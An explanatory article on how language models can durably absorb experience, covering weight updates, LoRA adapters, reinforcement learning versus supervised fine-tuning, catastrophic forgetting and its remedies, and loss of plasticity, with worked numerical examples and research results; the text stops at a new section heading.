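# How an AI model can durably absorb experience: weight updates, learned modules, architecture changes, self-generated training data and automated post-training

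## What it means for a model to absorb experience

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples. Together, the weights determine how probable the network makes each possible next token, so whatever the model can do unaided is encoded in them.

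Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they run the network over a huge amount of text while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model example answers and makes them more probable, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes each one more or less probable according to its score, or reward.

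Once the developer releases the model, its weights normally stop changing, and the model is then called frozen. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an October 2026 column in Mint, explains that the documents users supply to a frozen model and the preferences they ask it to remember do not become part of the model.

A frozen model can still use new information because its output depends on its context as well as its weights. The context is the text the model can read while it produces an answer, such as the request, the conversation so far, documents and results from tools. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the context to working memory and the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. Patel gave a rough estimate of the gap using a version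 of Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion weights. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 0.07 bits of weight storage per token. For each token in its context, the same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, about 35 million times as much. Storage is a loose proxy for learning, but the difference helps explain why a model can answer detailed questions about a chapter pasted into its context and only vague ones about a book from its training.

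The context does not last beyond the conversation. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon with a coding assistant, and after several failures the assistant finds that the company's tests run only if a certain database starts first. The assistant can use that lesson for the rest of the conversation because it is in the context. The next morning, a new conversation begins with an empty context and the same weights, and the assistant makes the same mistake again. Products with a "memory" feature reduce this problem by storing text and putting it back into the context. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI amnesia* that a model in a basic setup does not recall an earlier conversation by itself; the application has to supply the information again. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and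 can follow a conversation but forms no new memories, and so has to rely on a diary.

### A test for absorption

Experience here means the record of what a system did, what happened and what feedback it received. A model absorbs experience when that experience causes a lasting change that improves its performance after the record is no longer in the context. Many papers call this "internalization" or "consolidation".

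The definition gives us a two-part test. Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example succeeds on 30% of fresh tasks in the same company's code with an empty context, and on 75% with the afternoon's transcript in context (these numbers are invented). Engineers then update the model, clear the context and run the tasks again. If the model scores 70%, it has kept most of the gain, and if it scores 30%, it has kept none. The engineers also rerun unrelated tests, such as translation and arithmetic. If those scores have dropped from 90% to 60%, the model has gained one ability at the expense of others and fails the second part of the test. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) expresses the two parts as ratios: the share of the context's benefit recovered without the context, and the share of unrelated performance kept.

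Each part of the definition excludes something. The tasks must be new, because a model that can only recite the transcript has not learned from it. The experience must cause the improvement, which excludes a new version that does better only because its developer used more chips. The change must also last. In their survey of the field, *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exclude sampling many answers and keeping the best, because this can improve the reply to one query but leaves the system unchanged. Even a change to the weights can fail this requirement. In test-time training, software changes some weights while the model is answering and often resets them afterwards, which removes the gain.

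### Five cases

A model has not durably absorbed what it learns in a long conversation, because that knowledge is only in the context and is lost when the context is cleared. A bigger context only delays the loss. Few people dispute this, but they disagree about whether it matters. Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) describes the optimists' view that if six months of work fitted into a context, none of it would need to go into the weights. Current practice falls well short of that. When a conversation outgrows the context, many coding assistants replace it with a summary, and later summarise the summary. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that 36.8% of the knowledge remained after three such cycles, compared with 80.4% when further training put the same experience into the weights. Summarising was worst at preserving corrections to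 working methods and facts about particular projects, which make up much of what an assistant learns on the job.

A saved notebook is the most disputed case. The assistant writes "start the database first" in a file, and the application puts the file into the next context. The model alone clearly fails the test, because the gain disappears when the note is removed. Someone who counts the model and its files as one system can reply that the system has learned, because it still performs better after the transcript is gone. *When Memories Get Good*, another LessWrong post, predicts that memories of this kind will become quite useful, but treats them as functionally the same as the summaries that carry a long conversation forward. Hou and colleagues grant that notes and rule files do part of the job of learning, but deny that they amount to learning, partly because in many products a person edits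 them. Under the narrower definition used here, a note is external memory and becomes absorbed experience only if something later moves its content into the model.

Memory can be internal to a model without being durable. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class text records as external memory. They class the weights as internal memory, along with the working data that a network builds up from its context. Under this scheme, a long conversation is partly in internal memory, even though it is lost when the session ends.

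Experience trained into an attached adapter counts as absorbed, with the small reservation that detaching the adapter removes the gain. The most common kind, the LoRA adapter, leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds to its output the result of passing the same input through two thin trainable matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Engineers train the adapter on the experience, and the gain remains after they clear the context. Deleting a file of notes would also remove the gain it provided, but an adapter differs from a file in that it acts directly on the network's arithmetic, takes up no room in the context and needs no search to find the right passage. Engineers can also merge the adapter into the original matrix, so that it is no longer a separate part that can be detached.

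In principle, a retrained model passes the test most clearly, since the new weights are the model, but it may fail the second half. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark called TRACE, in which training language models on one new task after another eroded their general ability, instruction-following and safety behaviour. A retrained model that has learned the database lesson but become worse at refusing dangerous requests has not passed the test.

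The last case is a successor trained on its predecessor's transcripts. A developer collects the logs of one model's work and adds the useful ones to the next model's training data. The successor starts the database first, even with an empty context, though the predecessor's weights never changed. Whether "the model" has absorbed anything depends on what counts as the model. A single network has not, but a product that keeps its name while its developer replaces the network every few months has, and this second sense is the one that matters for what AI systems can do over time.

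Training one model on another's outputs is ordinary practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers training "student" models on the outputs of stronger "teacher" models, and notes that copying a teacher cannot by itself advance the best existing capabilities. Transcripts of experience can carry more than the teacher's habits because they also record which attempts worked. It is hard to show that the transcripts caused a change in a successor model, because the successor usually differs from its predecessor in many other ways. A clean test would compare it with a second successor trained the same way but without the transcripts, which is expensive for a large model.

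### What changes, and who decides

Hou and colleagues sort methods by when learning happens, where the result is kept and how the update works. The ways experience can enter a model fit well in a grid, sorted by what changes and who decides on the change.

| What changes | Engineers decide | A fixed procedure decides | The model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A team fine-tunes a released model on user feedback | Software fine-tunes the model every night on the day's conversations | A model edits weights directly |
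| Learned module | A team trains an adapter for one customer | A memory module updates by a preset rule as text comes in | A model chooses which adapter to train, and on what |
| Architecture | A team replaces fixed layers with layers that keep learning | A program adds capacity whenever a new task arrives | An AI agent designs the altered network |
| Training data | Staff choose which transcripts to use | A filter keeps the transcripts that ended in success | A model writes its own exercises |
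| Training procedure | Staff choose the reward and the settings | A search program tries out settings | An AI agent plans and runs the post-training |

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* proposes the nightly procedure in the first row. The examples in the last column are newer. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model learns to write instructions for updating its own parameters from a given context. *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repairing a fault in a much smaller model by altering its weights, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited its own. In all of these, "the model decides" is true only to a degree. In the last experiment, researchers supplied the practice problems, capped the number of trial runs and switched off the training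 tools, while the model chose the edit and whether to submit it.

The bottom two rows have no effect on their own, so the rows are not competing alternatives. A file of exercises doesn't change a model until the model is trained on it. SEAL, a 2025 method in which a model writes its own training data, therefore ends in a weight update like any other fine-tuning. An adapter's weights also come from training. Some methods move experience from one carrier to another over time. Hou and colleagues describe SKILL0, which first collects reusable skills in a library outside the model and then trains selected ones into the parameters. Because self-generated data takes effect through weight updates, it makes little sense to ask which of the two works better, but one can compare self-generated data with human-written data, given the same update.

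### Forgetting, plasticity and distance

Any method that changes shared weights runs into catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when later training alters the weights they depend on. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, demonstrated this by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. The network averaged 89% accuracy across the tasks after five passes through all the examples in shuffled order, but 43% after five passes through each task in turn, a difference due to the order of the examples.

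Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning new things. It conflicts with protecting old abilities, since keeping all the weights fixed would prevent forgetting but also stop the model from learning. Most methods for absorbing experience are a compromise between the two, for instance updating only some weights or mixing old examples in with the new.

Researchers often measure how far an update has moved a model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over possible next tokens, the divergence from P to Q is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P / Q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Researchers have to state the direction because the divergence from P to Q can differ from the divergence from Q to P. For example, if P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and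 0.1 while Q gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37 from P to Q and about 0.51 from Q to P, using natural logarithms.

KL divergence also serves as a training target. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. This teaches the student more than a single correct answer would, because it also learns which alternatives the teacher ranked close behind. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "distillation" more loosely, for any training on a teacher's outputs.) In context distillation, the teacher sees extra text that the student does not, such as the note about the database. Teacher and student can start as the same model. If the student learns to match the teacher without seeing the note, its weights now contain what the teacher got from the note.

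Training methods also differ in who wrote the training text. A "policy" is the model regarded as a rule for choosing the next token. On-policy training uses text that the current model has just written, as reinforcement learning usually does. Off-policy training uses text from human experts, a different model, or an old version of the same model. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model, and so to forget less, whereas supervised fine-tuning on outside text can move the model much further from where it started.

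### Backward and forward transfer

Forgetting is one half of a broader question, how learning one thing affects performance on others. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and forward transfer the effect of earlier learning on tasks not yet trained. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave both a formula. Train a model on T tasks in order, and after each one test it on all of them. Write R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and b(j) for the accuracy on task j before any training. Then:

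BWT = [ (R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1)) ] / (T − 1)

FWT = [ (R(1,2) − b(2)) + … + (R(T−1,T) − b(T)) ] / (T − 1)

BWT compares the model's accuracy on each earlier task at the end of the sequence with its accuracy just after training on that task. FWT compares the model's accuracy on each later task, just before training on that task, with a baseline measured before the sequence begins. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took that baseline from a network with random weights. For a language model, the natural counterpart is the checkpoint (the saved version of the weights) from which the sequence starts.

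Here is an invented example with three tasks, trained from left to right. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Spreadsheet formulas | Database queries | Charting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| After spreadsheet formulas | 80 | 35 | 15 |
| After database queries | 70 | 85 | 25 |
| After charting code | 65 | 88 | 90 |

For backward transfer, spreadsheet formulas fell from 80 to 65 (−15) and database queries rose from 85 to 88 (+3), for an average of (−15 + 3) / 2 = −6 points. For forward transfer, database queries scored 35 just before their own training, 15 above their baseline of 20, and charting code scored 25, 10 above its baseline of 15. The average is (15 + 10) / 2 = +12.5 points. Earlier training therefore helped with later tasks, while later training did some damage to earlier skills. The −6 average understates the worst loss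 in the table, because the small gain in database queries partly offsets a drop of nearly a fifth in the spreadsheet score.

Definitions of forward transfer vary, and the choice can change the conclusion. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the model's accuracy on each task, measured just after training on it, with that of a separate model trained only on that task. If the separate models reach 82 on database queries and 92 on charting code, the same table gives ((85 − 82) + (90 − 92)) / 2 = +0.5 points, which is close to zero. The first formula measures the head start, while the second measures whether it still makes a difference after training on the task.

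Neither formula covers abilities outside the table. If the three rounds of training had also ruined the model's arithmetic, BWT would still be −6. To apply the absorption test, engineers have to add columns for skills that none of the training targeted and check that those scores stay the same from the first row to the last.

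## Updating the weights by further training, and why models forget

The most direct way to make a model absorb experience is to keep training it. Engineers start from the released weights, turn the experience into examples or rewards, and run the same kind of algorithm that produced the weights. This usually teaches the model the new material, but it can also make the model forget other things it had learned.

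### One gradient update

Suppose engineers want the coding assistant to learn the sentence "Before running the tests, start the database". Training handles the sentence one token at a time. Software feeds the network the words up to "start the", and the network returns a probability for every possible next token, say 10% for "database", 70% for "server" and 20% for all other tokens combined. The loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, which here is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

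A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the network's arithmetic. For each weight, it computes how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Finally, the software moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Engineers choose the learning rate, often between 0.000001 and 0.001. The software averages the slopes over a batch of examples before each step. It also usually passes them through an optimiser called Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent slopes and uses them to rescale that weight's step.

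At the network's output, the effect is easy to describe. The network gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The update pushes the right token's score up by one minus its probability (+0.9 for "database") and every other token's score down by its own probability (−0.7 for "server"). But the weights that produce this push also take part in other predictions. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, start from a standard approximation for the side effect of one small step:

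change in another token's log-probability ≈ learning rate × (gradient of that log-probability · gradient of the trained token's log-probability)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is positive, learning about the database also improves the other prediction. If it is negative, learning about the database makes the other prediction worse, which is how forgetting starts.

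### Example answers or a reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats this step for every token of every example answer. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. SFT minimises:

SFT loss = − average of log π(y | x), over prompts x with example answers y

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers from a human expert, a stronger model or a transcript of a successful attempt. This limits what a model can learn from raw experience this way, since the log of a failed attempt contains no example of the solution.

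Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score answers instead. The model writes the answers itself, and training minimises a similar expression, here in the form used by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*:

RL loss = − average of advantage(x, y) × log π(y | x), over prompts x and answers y that the model has just written

In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts to fix a bug earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, before GRPO rescales them. The update makes the successful answer more probable and the failures less so. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. RL therefore works only if the model already succeeds some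 of the time.

Models also learn slowly from reinforcement learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, estimates that a pass-or-fail reward carries about one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt was. The information in an SFT example grows with its length and can be thousands of times greater.

### Training a small addition to each matrix

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. With a LoRA adapter, the original matrix W stays fixed, and for an input x the layer's output becomes:

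output = W x + B A x

Training changes only the thin matrices A and B. In a rank-16 adapter for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the earlier example, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. B normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

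Much of the saving is in memory, since Adam stores running averages for every weight it trains, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reported training up to 10,000 times fewer weights and using a third of the memory. Small adapters suit RL particularly well. In *Simple Recipe Works*, an adapter with about 100 million weights had far more capacity than it needed to store one bit of information from each of 50,000 attempts.

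Freezing W does not prevent forgetting. The model's behaviour depends on both W and the adapter, so an adapter that changes the answers to new prompts can also change the answers to old ones. Engineers can limit this by keeping a separate adapter for each task, which is a way of adding learned modules.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A model with two weights shows why forgetting happens even when a model has the capacity to fit both the old and new tasks. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights start at (1, 1), which fit an old task where the input (1, 1) has a target of 2. Engineers then train it on a new task where the input (1, 0) has a target of 3.

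The model's first output is 1, an error of −2. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope of the loss for each weight is the error times that weight's input, which gives (−2, 0). With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step adds (1, 0) to the weights.

| | Weights | New task (target 3) | Old task (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| After one step | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
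| After two steps | (2.5, 1) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| End of training | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| A solution that training missed | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 |

Training solves the new task but ruins the old one, although the weights (3, −1) would fit both. It doesn't reach those weights because the new task's second input is zero, so the slope for the second weight is zero at every step and that weight never changes. Similarly, in a large network with billions of weights, many settings fit the new examples, but those examples alone do not determine which settings keep the old abilities.

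### What each remedy protects

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, which directly protects performance on the old task. In the two-weight model, training on both examples leads to (3, −1), the only weights with no error on either. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour, SFT on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, even though the model could represent both, and that replay prevents this. Replay requires engineers to have suitable old examples and to train on them again, which takes extra computation.

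Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects individual weights. It estimates how important each weight was to the old task and adds a penalty to the new loss:

penalty = (λ / 2) × sum over weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to the old task. With λ and both importances set to 1, training ends at (2, 1), where the model wrongly outputs 2 on the new task and 3 on the old one. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it penalizes a rise in the first even when a fall in the second offsets it.

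Orthogonal updates instead protect directions in weight space. The old output depends on the sum of the two weights, so it stays the same if a step raises one weight as much as it lowers the other. Removing the part of the first step that changes the sum turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), and further steps of this kind bring the weights to (3, −1). Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory applies the idea more loosely, keeping some old examples and altering any update that would raise the loss on them.

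The remaining remedy is to stay close to the old model, but the result depends on how one measures closeness. The weights (3, 1) are a distance of 2 from the starting point, compared with 2.8 for (3, −1), so favoring small weight changes would lead to (3, 1), which causes forgetting. Measuring the change in the model's outputs on old inputs would correctly lead to (3, −1), but a general-purpose language model has a practically endless list of old tasks to check.

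### Distance from the old model

Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by finding that forgetting could be predicted from the new task alone. They trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they ran SFT and RL separately. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the old model. Because settings such as the learning rate affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As RL improved the new skill, performance on earlier tasks barely changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, most steeply in mathematics.

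To find out why, the team trained a small network to label images of digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different patterns of output were equally correct. They measured forgetting on a separate task, recognising clothes. The KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. It accounted for 96% of the variation, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

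RL tends to keep this divergence small because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives one correct wording with probability 0.3, another correct wording with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. In the idealised case, RL removes the wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. SFT on examples that all use the second wording would move the probabilities to 0 and 1. Both models are always right, but the divergence from the new distribution to the original is 0.92 after RL and 2.30 after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the fully correct solution closest to the original model by this measure. Their best predictor uses KL divergence in the opposite direction, but the direction used in the proof did nearly as well in the digit experiment,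 at 93%.

SFT can also limit forgetting if it uses the right examples. In the digit task, the team worked out which correct labels lay closest to the original model's outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. SFT on answers that the model had generated once, before training, still caused more forgetting than RL. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, and took less computation than generating them at every step.

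Still, KL divergence on the new task cannot be the whole explanation. In the two-weight model, (3, 1) and (3, −1) give the same output on the new task, so no measurement on that task can distinguish them. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found a case in which RL preserved more old ability than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. This is weak evidence against the rule, because they measured the divergence on old tasks, used a single 3-billion-weight model and started the RL run from the SFT model.

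*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stronger qualification. The team used RL to train two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. SFT caused broader losses, especially in Gemma, whose example answers came from a Qwen model. In Qwen's solutions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. The team argues that RL favours strategies that work on the training problems and makes others rare, which hurts any task that depends on those other strategies. RL therefore tends to preserve old skills better than SFT does, but engineers cannot assume that an RL update will leave them intact.

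### Sudden and gradual damage

Some training tokens cause much more forgetting than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT data contain many tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, while text the model wrote contains few. Leaving those tokens out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues measure the conflict by summing the squared pushes on the token scores. In the database example, the total is about 1.3. If the model had given "database" 1% and "server" 98%, it would be about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. Ignoring tokens with totals above 1.5 or 1.8 prevented much of the sudden damage, which they call collision, and changed the score on the new mathematics task by at most 2.6 points. A cutoff of 1.0 removed so many ordinary tokens that the models learned much less.

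Filtering did little against erosion, in which many weak conflicts slowly build up, though no single update looks dangerous. For example, a model trained on worked mathematics solutions gradually becomes more likely to begin any answer with a phrase like "To solve this", even when a multiple-choice question calls for a single letter. Using a different answer format in the new training data from the one used in deployment preserved the old behaviour better, and the models still learned the mathematics.

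### Why constrained updates still forget

Orthogonal updates worked perfectly in the two-weight model because the harmful direction never changed. In a real network it changes as the weights move. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, an October 2026 study, examined what this does to methods that check each update against a stored gradient from old examples. They split the change in the old task's loss over a training run into four parts:

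change in old loss = stored constraint + probe mismatch + staleness + finite-step remainder

The check controls only the stored constraint, which is the effect that the stored gradient predicts. Probe mismatch arises because a few stored examples do not represent all the old behaviour. Staleness arises because the stored gradient comes from earlier weights. The remainder arises because a gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, but the slope changes as an update moves the weights.

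A two-dimensional example shows how badly the check can fail. Let the old loss be half the squared distance from (0, 0). At (1, 0), the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0). Suppose the software stores that gradient and takes four steps of (0, 0.5). Each step is perpendicular to the stored gradient, so it passes the check. The weights end at (1, 2), where the loss is 2.5, five times what it was.

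The team saw the same failure in language models. They used LoRA-style adapters to teach Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion weights to label the sentiment of a text with codes, while constraining the updates to protect old answers. All 8,192 updates met the constraint, but the Mistral models still got only about 4% of the old answers right, down from 100% before training.

In a follow-up experiment, constraining the gradient before Adam processed it preserved far more of the old answers than constraining the finished update afterwards. The first method kept 98% and the second kept 7%. On two further sets of old prompts, with stricter marking, the figures were 55% and 4%. The models that finished at 98% gave only 30% of the old answers after 16 of the 128 updates, then recovered. Replay, with old examples making up 10% of all the training examples, also finished at 98%, but was still at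 91% after 16 updates and kept 74% under the stricter marking.

Ma and colleagues also trained Mistral to classify news, then to judge sentiment, and then to extract information into a structured format. The table gives accuracy on the first two tasks, just after the model learned each one and again after it had trained on all three. CLoRA and OPLoRA steer adapters away from protected directions.

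| Method | News: when learned → end | Sentiment: when learned → end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 82% → 55% | 95% → 78% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82% → 54% | 94% → 78% |
| CLoRA | 83% → 50% | 94% → 91% |
| OPLoRA | 86% → 74% | 93% → 70% |
| Replay | 82% → 81% | 94% → 92% |

These are averages of only two runs, so small differences mean little, but replay is the only method here that protected both tasks. OPLoRA preserved its chosen directions almost perfectly, but the model still lost much of its sentiment accuracy. Those directions came from the original weights, before the model had learned either task.

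Replay sometimes made forgetting worse. When the new task was ordinary sentiment labelling or information extraction, SFT alone kept 99% and 98% of old answers on the stricter sets, but adding replay lowered these figures to 90% and 75%. Whether replay helps depends partly on which old examples are used.

### Twenty facts, written one after another

A deployed model that learned every day would need many updates, each applied to weights that earlier updates had changed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They wrote twenty facts into Qwen3-4B, training a new rank-16 LoRA adapter for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting on the next.

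The main comparison was between training on the same sentence repeated in two formats (repeated-statement training) and training on 24 different examples (varied-example training). The varied examples included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. The test questions were new. Some required recalling or rewording the fact, and others required applying it or combining it with other knowledge, for instance to decide whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking accepted only answers that reached the right conclusion, while lenient marking also accepted answers that stated the fact but did not properly answer the question.

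After training on a single fact, models that saw repeated statements scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring, compared with 3 to 4 points for models that saw varied examples. The models trained on repeated statements could recite the fact but not use it. Increasing the repetition from 24 training steps to 192 did not fix this. Training on 24 varied recall questions and rewordings cut the gap from 27 points to 5, even though none of them applied the fact.

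The difference was much larger after the models had trained on all twenty facts. On questions about the first nineteen, the model trained on repeated statements scored 1% under strict marking, and the model trained on varied examples scored 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%. Three kinds of distillation, discussed in the next section, scored between 13% and 31%.

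In a further experiment, the team taught a model one fact using either kind of data, then ten more facts using either kind, and tested the first. The result suggests that the benefit of varied examples comes from something other than storing a fact more firmly so that it survives later training.

| | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
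| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the team taught the first fact made no clear difference to retention, but using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by almost 38 points. Whether a model keeps what it has learned may therefore depend mostly on how its developer trains it afterwards. Part of the benefit may come from smaller weight changes, since varied examples changed the weights less than repeated statements did over the same number of steps.

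The model seems to have kept some trace of the lost facts even as newer ones replaced them in its answers. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. Across three repetitions of the repeated-statement experiment, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In the median case, 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact taught later. The team did not show that anyone could recover the lost facts from these traces.

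They also tested orthogonal adapters. Instead of merging each adapter, they kept all of them active and penalised a new one for reading its input along the same directions as earlier ones:

penalty = λ × sum over earlier adapters of ‖A(earlier) × A(new)ᵀ‖²

A is the LoRA matrix that receives the layer's input, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of the product. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Strict accuracy on questions that required applying or combining the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit in three runs. The adapters hardly overlapped even without the penalty, so this kind of overlap probably did not cause most of the forgetting.

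Even the best result does not meet the standard for absorption set out earlier. Teaching the model twenty facts with varied examples lowered its average score on general mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%. A week of work would provide far more experience than these twenty sentences. However, most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned, which made them unusually hard to absorb, so ordinary workplace lessons might do less damage.

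### When a model stops learning well

Loss of plasticity is a separate failure from forgetting, because a model could remember every old task and still learn new ones more slowly. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in networks trained for a long time on changing image tasks. Smaller networks were affected sooner. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, periodically resets units that have become nearly inactive.

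For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge's *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained small GPT-style models, with 5 million to 314 million weights outside the token tables, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned Vietnamese.

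Training on other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually more training made every model slower to learn it. The slowdown began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The slowdown was small, and differences between the languages often obscured it. It also appeared in three models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task were not the only cause.

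They fitted a formula to the starting point of the decline:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tokens before the decline by about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. If it held for a model with 70 billion weights, the decline would begin at about 60 trillion tokens, four times the amount used to train the Llama 3 model described earlier. That model size is more than 200 times larger than any in the experiment, so the estimate is at most a rough indication that large models have some margin before the decline.

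Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. After the same kind of instruction training, a version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% worse on several tests than one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-weight version showed no decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count the smaller model's decline as loss of plasticity, and both results fit their formula, but much of the decline was forgetting. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, a weight change of the same size destroyed more of what a model had learned if the model had been pre-trained for longer.

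Further training on one subject can also make other subjects harder to learn. Ren and colleagues trained language models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed. Later checkpoints were slower to learn mathematics, programming and general question-answering, but no slower to learn more biomedical text. The team traced part of the problem to the readout, the final matrix that turns the network's internal state into token scores. During training, the learning signal passes back through this matrix to the earlier layers, and the signal for unfamiliar subjects had become weaker. Restoring the original readout recovered some of the lost speed, and also resetting the last four layers recovered only a little more. The team used these resets to diagnose the problem and does not propose them as a remedy for deployed models, which would also need to keep what they had learned during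 the further training.

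## Distilling lessons from the context into the weights

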